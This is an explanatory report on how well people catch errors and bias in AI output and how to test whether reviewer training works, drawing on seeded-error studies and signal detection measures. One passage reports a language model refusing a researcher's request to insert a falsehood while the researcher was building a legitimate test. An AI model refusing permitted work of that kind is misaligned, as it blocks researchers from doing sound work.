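# Training people to catch errors and bias in AI outputs: what the evidence shows

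## What a reviewer of AI output has to do

Reviewing AI output means checking what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a summary, a translation, a medical finding or a legal brief, and the reviewer can accept, correct or reject it. Much of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write fluent text on almost any subject but get some of it wrong. Organisations that use them commonly have a person check for mistakes, and when that person misses them, the usual remedy is training.

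*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought that it never does. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said that they check at least some of the time. These answers about checking are self-reported and don't show whether it finds mistakes.

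### Five faults in one paragraph

Suppose that a town library surveys 400 of its users and asks a language model to summarise the results. The example is fictitious, but every fault in it is a common one. The summary reads:

> Of the 400 library users surveyed, 70% want longer evening hours. A 2019 article by Marwick and Tolland in the Library Quarterly found the same demand in twelve other towns. Visits rose in the year after the library began opening on Saturdays, so longer hours bring in more visitors. Retired residents asked for a quieter reading room, while immigrant residents complained about the noise.

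The 70% is a false fact, because 240 of the 400 people surveyed, or 60%, wanted longer evening hours. The article by Marwick and Tolland is an invented source, although the journal is real. The sentence about Saturdays contains a reasoning slip, because visits may have risen for some other reason. This would be a slip even if every figure behind it were right. The last sentence is slanted, because both groups ticked "too noisy" on the form, but the model described one group's answer as a request and the other's as a complaint.

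The remaining fault is that the summary leaves out who was surveyed. Library staff gave the form only to people who came in after five o'clock, the people most likely to want evening hours. This is on the first page of the survey report, but a reader couldn't tell it from the summary.

Researchers have counted invented sources more thoroughly than the other errors. Invented sources are one form of hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its source. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*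 (2026), the audit found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, whose authors could have looked them up.

Fabricated references are hard to spot partly because they contain real details. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier count in which every fabricated reference named a real journal. Web links appeared in 18% of the fabricated references and only 5% of the real ones, though a hurried reader might take a link as a good sign. False entries also often appear among genuine ones, according to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026). That paper found 275 papers with hallucinated references at language-technology conferences in 2025, up from 20 the year before.

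The same fault appears in court filings. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that the public prosecutor for England and Wales had again cited a case that does not exist. A reviewer who checks only whether a case exists will miss real cases cited for points they do not make. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) dealt with a motion containing such citations in April 2025. One citation included a quotation that is not in the cited case, and the judge could not find it in any other. According to the law firm Morris James (2025), the litigant had drafted the motion with generative AI and wrongly insisted that he had confirmed all the citations.

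Omissions and slanted treatment get less attention. Kelley and colleagues asked how often generative AI makes five kinds of mistakes: wrong facts, made-up things, statements that experts would dispute, typing and grammar errors, and failure to follow instructions. The list did not include omission or slant. Yet unequal treatment can appear even in a reference list. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, among 3,451 citations checked from four models, more than 80% of those for prompts about lower-income countries were hallucinated.

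### Four steps, each of which can fail

To catch any of these faults, a reviewer has to suspect that something may be wrong, look for evidence, judge what the evidence shows, and act on that judgement. Failing at any one of these steps can let a fault through.

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check a result when it looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they already know. The library summary would not have prompted them to check. The researchers point out that these people may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot.

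Careless work used to be easier to recognise because it usually looked careless. Polished prose took education and editing, so it was a rough sign that the writer had taken trouble over the content too. Language models now produce polished prose with almost no effort from the writer. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of later publication in papers with no detected AI help, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. The study could only infer AI help from word patterns in abstracts and cannot establish cause, but reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

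*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people without expertise in the topics rated short scholarly summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, and others were fabrications of matching length and tone, including one about silk-making under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. When readers had only the text to go on, they rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference well within chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". These readers got little help from the prose, but the experiment used only a handful of texts on three topics, so it cannot show that readers never tell the difference.

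Omissions may be especially hard to notice in fluent text. According to research reviewed in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), readers tend to find easy text more credible whatever its content. A version in simple language can also depart from a difficult source. The library summary reads more smoothly without the awkward detail about who received the form.

When people talk about verification, they most often mean the step of looking for evidence. A quarter of those who answered the checking question in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said that they compare results with other sources. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they use to save time. How a reviewer looks for evidence also depends on the fault. The reviewer can find the false percentage by checking the table in the survey being summarized, and the invented article by searching the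 journal. No document will reveal the slip about Saturdays, so the reviewer has to think it through. The omission takes the most work to find, because nothing in the summary hints at it and the reviewer has to read the full survey report.

Reviewers can misjudge an answer even when the evidence is in front of them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people had to decide whether AI-generated answers were correct, using either the source document alone, passages that a search tool had picked from it, or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made the work more efficient, but the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and become worse at detecting incorrect ones. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

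After finding an error, the reviewer has to act on it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants pointed out in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so ignorance of the technology is an unlikely explanation. A reviewer can also fail to act by staying silent. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge, quoted an earlier ruling about a lawyer who knew before filing that the text of a fake case "could not be found but kept silent".

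### Counting catches and false alarms

Two figures describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. The table gives invented results for a reviewer checking a batch of 100 summaries, of which 20 are wrong and 80 correct. It shows the reviewer's results before a training course and two possible results after it.

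| | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% | 84 of 100 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 80% | 30% | 72 of 100 |
| After, if better at telling them apart | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 10% | 88 of 100 |

The two courses are equally successful if judged only by catch rate. But the reviewer who has merely become more suspicious catches four more errors and also rejects sixteen more correct summaries. That may be acceptable when a missed error could injure a patient, but it probably isn't for routine correspondence. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate and be useless. To distinguish the two kinds of change, psychologists measure both sensitivity (how well a person tells wrong from correct) and criterion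 (how much suspicion the person needs before rejecting).

Because catching an error takes four steps, a course that improves only one of them also has a limited effect. Suppose a reviewer faced with a wrong output completes each step 80% of the time, provided the previous ones went well. The reviewer then catches about 41% of wrong outputs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A course that made the reviewer suspect every wrong output, but changed nothing else, would raise that to only about 51%.

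### Names for what goes wrong

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and other automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that it can persist despite contradictory information. It produces two kinds of error. A reviewer who approves the 70% figure while the survey open on the desk shows 60% makes a commission error, by following a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who never notices the problem with the evening forms, because the summary did not mention it, makes an omission error. The term refers to the reviewer's failure to notice the problem, not to the model's failure to mention it.

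Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note the objection that inferring complacency from missed errors is circular, since it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. They describe an alternative, which is to compare how often people check with how often they ideally should. Someone with other work to do may be right to look less often at a system that rarely fails. The ideal rate is hard to set. In one attempt, *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to verify every reference that a model generates from memory, but only a 25% sample of the details that a tool extracts directly from a paper.

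Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both terms apply whatever the cause. Before the course, the reviewer in the table accepted eight wrong summaries (overreliance) and rejected eight correct ones (underreliance).

"Bias" has several meanings, and course titles rarely make clear which one the course covers. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to defer too readily to the AI. Social bias is a systematic difference in how the AI system treats or describes groups of people, as with the retired and the immigrant residents. Researchers also use the word for any consistent skew, such as the "popularity bias" of models that suggest heavily cited papers over obscure ones. A reviewer could learn to spot slanted descriptions of immigrants and still defer to the AI on percentages.

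Researchers disagree about whether training can help with any of this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of automated and decision-support systems, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* cites recent research to argue that people can learn to trust AI appropriately, without over-relying on it or rejecting it by reflex. The 2010 review predates modern language models, while the newer paper describes a course whose design depends on its claim being true. The evidence needs to show whether teaching people about errors and bias makes them catch more wrong outputs, and how many correct ones they reject as a result.

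## How many errors reviewers catch before any training

A course deserves credit only for errors that its participants would otherwise have missed, so judging training starts with measuring how much untrained reviewers miss. Researchers measure this with seeded errors, which they put into an output on purpose so that they know what a reviewer should catch. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used this method with people checking material close to what they handle at work. The reviewers received no training first, though those in one study were warned that the AI could be wrong.

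### Most of the errors got through

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a large trial of this kind in a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They recruited human resources and finance managers who regularly review documents at work, and gave each of them five documents with planted errors. The human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budget papers. They had 20 minutes to get through as many as possible and mark anything that looked wrong. The analysis covers 813 managers. Those who believed that an AI tool had drafted the documents caught about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of their flags were correct.

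In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found a similar catch rate with very different material. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasons for each item and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They told the reviewers to verify the assistant's scores and not copy them, but didn't tell them that any had been altered. The reviewers disagreed (an agreement rating of 1 or 2) with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores.

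Doctors editing replies to patients did worse, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each one. Only one physician addressed all four. However, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. The average rests on only 80 decisions, four for each physician, but a group of reliable checkers would be very unlikely to miss so many errors.

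Reviewers catch larger errors more often, but they still miss many of the largest ones. In the study by Dong and colleagues, reviewers doubted 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Four points is the full width of the scale, so in those cases the system had given a video roughly the lowest possible score and the reviewers saw the highest, or the reverse.

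Real errors may be harder to catch than the ones in this study. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but dropped eight, either because the experts had no clear consensus on the item or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. That was sensible, since it would be unfair to fault people for missing errors they couldn't check. But AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers can't check from the material in front of them, and the 44% doesn't cover those.

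### Whether it matters that an AI made the mistake

People also miss errors in each other's work. If reviewers catch at least as many errors in AI output as in a colleague's work, teaching them about automation bias addresses the wrong problem. Researchers can test this by showing people identical work and changing only the stated author.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, which had five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers believed the mark came from a colleague, and half believed it came from an AI grading system. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the student deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the student deserved 2. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers only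 had to count them.

The teachers then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured what they call the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between that mark and the deserved one:

gap = |teacher's mark − deserved mark|

The gap would be 3 for a teacher who left the 5 alone and 0 for one who corrected it fully. When the mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if the teachers thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and experience, the AI label added 0.30 points, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap.

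When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The average gap was 1.94 points for a colleague's mark and 1.82 for an AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result, because teachers gave the AI more credit than a colleague only when the mark was too strict.

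The AI label also explains only a small part of the gap between teachers' marks and the deserved ones. Teachers who saw a colleague's mark and a full list of right and wrong answers still ended up 1.4 points away from the deserved mark in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one, so a course that removed all deference to AI would leave most of the gap in place. Some of the gap may be deliberate. In their comments, teachers mentioned taking illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when they grade, which could lead them to give a weak exercise 4 instead of 2. Goulas and colleagues partly allowed for this by moving the deserved mark up or down a point, and the effect of the label remained.

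The tendency to give way to the AI's harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. In each comparison, it was small and statistically uncertain among the other teachers. The uncertainty ranges overlap for some of these comparisons, so the results are weak evidence for deciding whom to train, but they don't support the idea that people comfortable with technology make better checkers.

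The paper's explanation for this is less convincing. It attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. The team is now developing a training programme. Megalokonomou told Monash University that it's "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", but this experiment didn't compare types of training.

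In the trial by Wiles and colleagues, managers did not defer more to AI on average. One group believed an AI tool had written the documents, another believed a human employee called Alex had, and a third believed the writer was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them. All three groups caught about the same share of the errors. The label made a difference only at companies that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, where 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked. At those companies, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% for those who thought an AI tool had produced it. They also did 16% worse on a combined score for catching errors and flagging accurately.

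BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports this finding as 18% fewer errors found, without mentioning that it applies to a minority of the managers. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a later version of the paper, states the restriction correctly. Even for that minority the result is tentative. The label each manager saw was random, but companies decided for themselves whether to put AI on their organisation charts, and those that do tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI and found that none produced the same pattern. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the trial before it began, but the public entry lists only the three labels and the outcomes, not a split by organisation chart.

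### Noticing an error and correcting it

The Greek teachers had the evidence in front of them, and many still did not act on it fully. The EduPanel study separates noticing an error from acting on it more clearly, because it recorded both what reviewers thought of the AI's score and whether they changed their own. Reviewers doubted 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, but they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct score (17%).

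Dong and colleagues rightly conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating, but this isn't always a failure. These reviewers had scored every video before they saw the AI's opinion, so someone who thought the AI was wrong had good reason to keep a sound rating. When reviewers did change a rating after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the changes moved it towards the false score and away from the right one.

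In most workplaces, as in the physicians' study, the reviewer hasn't already done the job independently and the AI's draft goes out unless somebody changes it, so a doubt helps only if it leads to an edit. The study counted an error as caught only if the physician edited it out of the reply, so its figures can't show how many physicians felt uneasy about a draft and sent it anyway. This matters for choosing a course because reviewers who don't notice errors need to learn what to look for, while those who notice errors but leave them in may need more time, or a manager who accepts delays.

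Wiles and colleagues also let managers pass the document to a second reviewer, under two sets of terms. When a second reviewer cost nothing, nearly all managers asked for one (98% in the comparison group). Only about 45% asked when doing so earned them money if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost them money if they had caught more.

The paid version also tested whether the managers knew how well they had done. In the group that thought an AI tool had written the documents, at companies without AI agents on the chart, 58% made the choice that matched their actual performance, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Managers who miss most of the errors in a budget apparently have little sense that they missed them, so an employer will learn little by asking reviewers whether they need training.

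### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes don't know enough to judge an output, and the right response is to admit it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects that response in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI.

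The researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. They picked details too minor for anyone to have written much about online, and the language model got them wrong almost every time. If the AI had usually been right, following it would have been reasonable, and the researchers could not have distinguished sensible trust from blind trust.

In one experiment with 310 people, the AI gave wrong answers that the researchers had saved earlier. People without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from about 27% without the AI to 9% with it. Because people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence still rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of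 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as it does in many search engines, people declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had no AI.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In some conditions participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded them of this at every question, people with access to the AI consulted it less often than those without the incentive. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People with the same incentive and no AI declined 41% of the time. The participants had learned nothing new about films or AI, so the improvement came from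 taking more care. A training course may produce the same kind of improvement by making people feel that accuracy matters, whatever it teaches.

These figures don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three stronger models, which often answered correctly, though all three got one question wrong, about a vehicle in an Italian comedy. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. If they do, the harm would be much smaller, because most of the answers they took from it would be right. The experiment most closely matches the situation of a reviewer who uses AI on a subject where it is unreliable and has no way of telling that it is.

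### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The three catch rates (41%, 44% and about 33%) average 39%, but the studies measured different things, so the average is not a reliable estimate of how an untrained reviewer normally performs.

| Study | Reviewers | What counted as a catch | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Managers who thought an AI tool wrote the documents | Flagging the error | 41% | About 30% of flags were wrong |
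| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | Disagreeing with the wrong score | 44% | 10% of correct scores doubted |
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by PcMED Project | 20 primary care physicians | Editing the error out of the reply | About 33% | No figure |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | No catch rate, only distance from the deserved mark | No figure | None possible, as every mark was wrong |

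Doubting a score takes less effort than rewriting a reply to a patient, so the physicians might have matched the video reviewers if their study had counted doubts. The catch rate also depends partly on which ratings researchers choose to count as doubt. Dong and colleagues counted agreement ratings of 1 and 2. Including the neutral rating of 3 would have raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. To avoid relying on a cutoff, they also calculated how often a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct score. This happened 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

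The false alarm figures can't be compared directly either, because the managers' 30% is a share of the flags they raised, while the video reviewers' 10% is a share of the correct scores they saw. To calculate the managers' measure for the video study, we can use its reviewers' 312 judgements of planted errors and 960 of correct scores. They doubted about 137 wrong scores and 96 correct ones, so around 41% of their doubts were mistaken. That share depends heavily on how common errors are. If only five scores in every 100 had been wrong, equally skilled reviewers would have doubted about two wrong scores and nine or ten correct ones, so around 80% of their doubts would have been mistaken.

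The kind of error matters at least as much. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction of nearly nine tenths is far better than any result in the table, probably because misheard words often make no sense on the page and a doctor who was in the room remembers what the patient said. The same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. The same doctors would therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in a study that seeds mostly misheard words than in one that seeds mostly omissions.

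What reviewers see before an error also affects whether they catch it. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The managers saw no such run of correct work, since all five of their documents contained errors.

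Small changes in procedure can change the results even when the task stays the same. In all five of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people the same six film questions without AI and with no money at stake. The share of "I don't know" answers ranged from 17% to 44%. It was lowest in the experiment that asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, which the researchers suspect encouraged guessing. Since baselines can vary this much even when one team uses the same questions, an organisation can't rely on a baseline from someone else's study. It needs to test its own reviewers on its own documents and count whichever response its work depends on, whether that is a flag, a correction or a request for help.

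## Designing a test that shows whether training works

Suppose a town council wants to know whether a half-day course helps its staff check AI summaries of planning reports. If staff catch a larger share of the errors after the course, that doesn't prove the course worked. The second batch of summaries may have been easier to check, the staff may have taken more care because they knew someone was measuring them, or they may have started rejecting more of everything. A good test rules out these explanations.

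### Building the test

The council first needs seeded errors. It can take real AI summaries, have a planning officer verify them line by line, and then plant mistakes in some of them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a commercial test of AI skills that they are developing. When they instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the material, it refused and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. They now insert the errors with code after the model has replied. They add content that the source doesn't contain and leave out relevant content, since both errors are common in machine-written summaries.

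Reviewers must be able to find each error using the material they receive, and nothing in that material should hint at the errors. The council also has to decide whether staff may use AI during the test. Peh and colleagues gave their model the source and drafts containing errors, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A reviewer could paste everything into such a model and get a perfect score without reading it. If staff have the same tool at work, it makes sense to allow it, but the test then measures how well the staff and the tool perform together.

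Most of the summaries in the test should be correct, as most are at work, and some of the correct ones should look wrong. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. For example, a planning report might really record 312 objections to a bus shelter, and a reviewer who removes that figure from the summary because it sounds odd should lose marks.

Next, the council draws lots to decide which half of the staff take the course now and which half take it after the testing. Both groups check the same summaries in the same week. If staff volunteered instead, the keenest checkers might all end up in the trained group. The untrained group should spend its half-day on something equally serious, such as a briefing on the council's AI policy. This is because people can improve simply by taking more care, as they did in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia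 and colleagues.

Some of the planted errors should be kinds the course didn't cover. If it taught staff to spot invented sources and wrong percentages, the test should also contain omissions and reasoning slips, and the council should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind. Staff who improve only on the kinds they practised have still learned something useful, but the council shouldn't assume they will catch the rest. It should also rotate the errors, so that a summary that contains an error for some reviewers is correct for others. Otherwise an unusually difficult summary could distort the results.

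Finally, the council should test both groups again after a few months, with new summaries, before the untrained group takes the course. This would show whether any improvement lasts, which a test on the afternoon of the course can't do. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell true stories from false ones by 26.5%, but the improvement didn't last.

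### Better judgement or more suspicion

The council needs to work out from the results whether trained staff judge summaries better or just reject more of them. Psychologists developed signal detection theory for this kind of problem. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong, and that the reviewer rejects the output if this evidence passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but some correct outputs give more than some wrong ones, so any threshold lets some errors through or rejects some correct outputs.

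Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

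Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive, and lower rates become negative. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV does this conversion.

For example, a reviewer might check 20 wrong and 80 correct summaries before the course, and reject 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the correct ones. The catch rate is 50%, with a z of 0, and the false alarm rate is 10%, with a z of −1.28. So d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and c is −½(0 − 1.28) = 0.64. The table compares these scores with two possible results after the course.

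| | Wrong summaries rejected | Correct summaries rejected | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 of 100 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 14 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 1.28 | 0.12 | 76 of 100 |
| After, if better at telling them apart | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 86 of 100 |

In the middle row the reviewer catches four more errors, but d′ is unchanged because the reviewer has only lowered the threshold for flagging an error. A manager might have achieved the same by asking for stricter checking. The criterion (c) also falls in the last row, where judgement did improve, so a lower c is no reason to dismiss a course if d′ has risen.

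Greater suspicion can still be worth having. The reviewer in the middle row gains four catches at the price of ten more false alarms, which is a good bargain if a missed error costs more than two and a half times as much as a false alarm. Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best threshold. Simplified, it is:

β* = (share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

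A reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If 80 summaries are correct, 20 are wrong, and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, β* is 4. If a missed error is four times as bad, β* drops to 1, and the reviewer should reject on much weaker evidence.

A reviewer who catches every error has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. Even with this correction, d′ is of little use when a test contains very few errors. If there are only three, catching all three instead of two raises d′ by about 0.83, more than the whole improvement in the table.

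Papers also define these terms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice as a "false alarm", so what it calls a false alarm is a missed error in this report. The value of d′ is the same under either definition, but the sign of c reverses, so a reader who overlooks the difference will mistake credulous reviewers for suspicious ones.

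### A training result worth recalculating

Kamali and colleagues used these measures to test a 30-minute class for 32 US government intelligence analysts, who had to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. This task differs from finding mistakes in a summary, but training for either can make people suspicious of material that is fine. In an earlier study they cite, training raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

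Each analyst judged 40 images, took the class, and then judged 40 more. About half of the images were real. Half of the analysts saw set A before the class and set B after it, and the others saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not distort the measured effect of the class. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because analysts stopped mistaking real photographs for fakes.

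That figure doesn't measure the effect of the class. It comes from a part of the statistical model that compares one group's improvement with the other's. Both groups took the class, so its effect cancels out, leaving mainly the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. The same calculation gives 39.8 points for portraits, which can't be a real gain because analysts started at 69.3% and would have ended above 100%.

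The paper's published estimates allow a fairer comparison between analysts who saw a set of images before the class and those who saw the same set after it. Accuracy was 72% before and 78% after on set A, and 68% before and 73% after on set B, so the gain was between 5 and 6 points. The gain was larger on the AI-generated images (about 8 points) than on the real ones (about 3), the reverse of the paper's conclusion.

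The paper's signal detection analysis avoids the problem because it averages over both orders. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, which would be very unlikely by chance, and the criterion fell by 0.12, which could easily be chance. The analysts probably got better at telling the images apart, and may have become slightly more inclined to call an image fake. But Kamali and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 40 images. They also didn't test the analysts again later.

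### How many reviewers a test needs

A test with too few people can miss a real improvement or mistake luck for one. Suppose that untrained staff catch 40% of errors and the council hopes for 55% after the course. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of judgements needed in each group is then:

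n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.475. The answer is about 173.

This assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if 173 people each checked one wrong summary. In practice each reviewer checks several, and someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. If each reviewer judges six wrong summaries and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the council has to multiply the total by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. It then needs 346 judgements in each group, or about 58 reviewers.

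Having each reviewer check more summaries reduces the number of reviewers needed, but only to a point. With 12 wrong summaries each, the council would still need 47 reviewers per group, and it would need at least 35 however many summaries each reviewer checked. The size of the improvement it wants to detect matters far more. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 45%, the council would need about 512 reviewers per group, each judging six wrong summaries. With only 20 per group, the course would have to raise the catch rate to about 65% before the test could be expected to detect the improvement.

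These numbers cover only the catch rate. To detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20%, the council needs about 67 reviewers per group if each judges six correct summaries, or 47 if each judges 24. A council with 58 reviewers per group should therefore give each of them about 30 summaries, six wrong and 24 correct, perhaps spread over several days.

A test that is large enough to judge a course may still be too short to judge a person. Peh and colleagues stress that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. They give a standard formula for reliability, which runs from 0 for pure luck to 1 for a perfectly repeatable score:

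reliability with k tasks = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of a single task. At 0.2 per task, six wrong summaries give a reliability of only 0.6, and it takes 20 to reach 0.83. The council could use the shorter test to decide whether to keep the course, but it shouldn't use it to decide who is fit to review.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial that people are most likely to cite as proof that AI training fails. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

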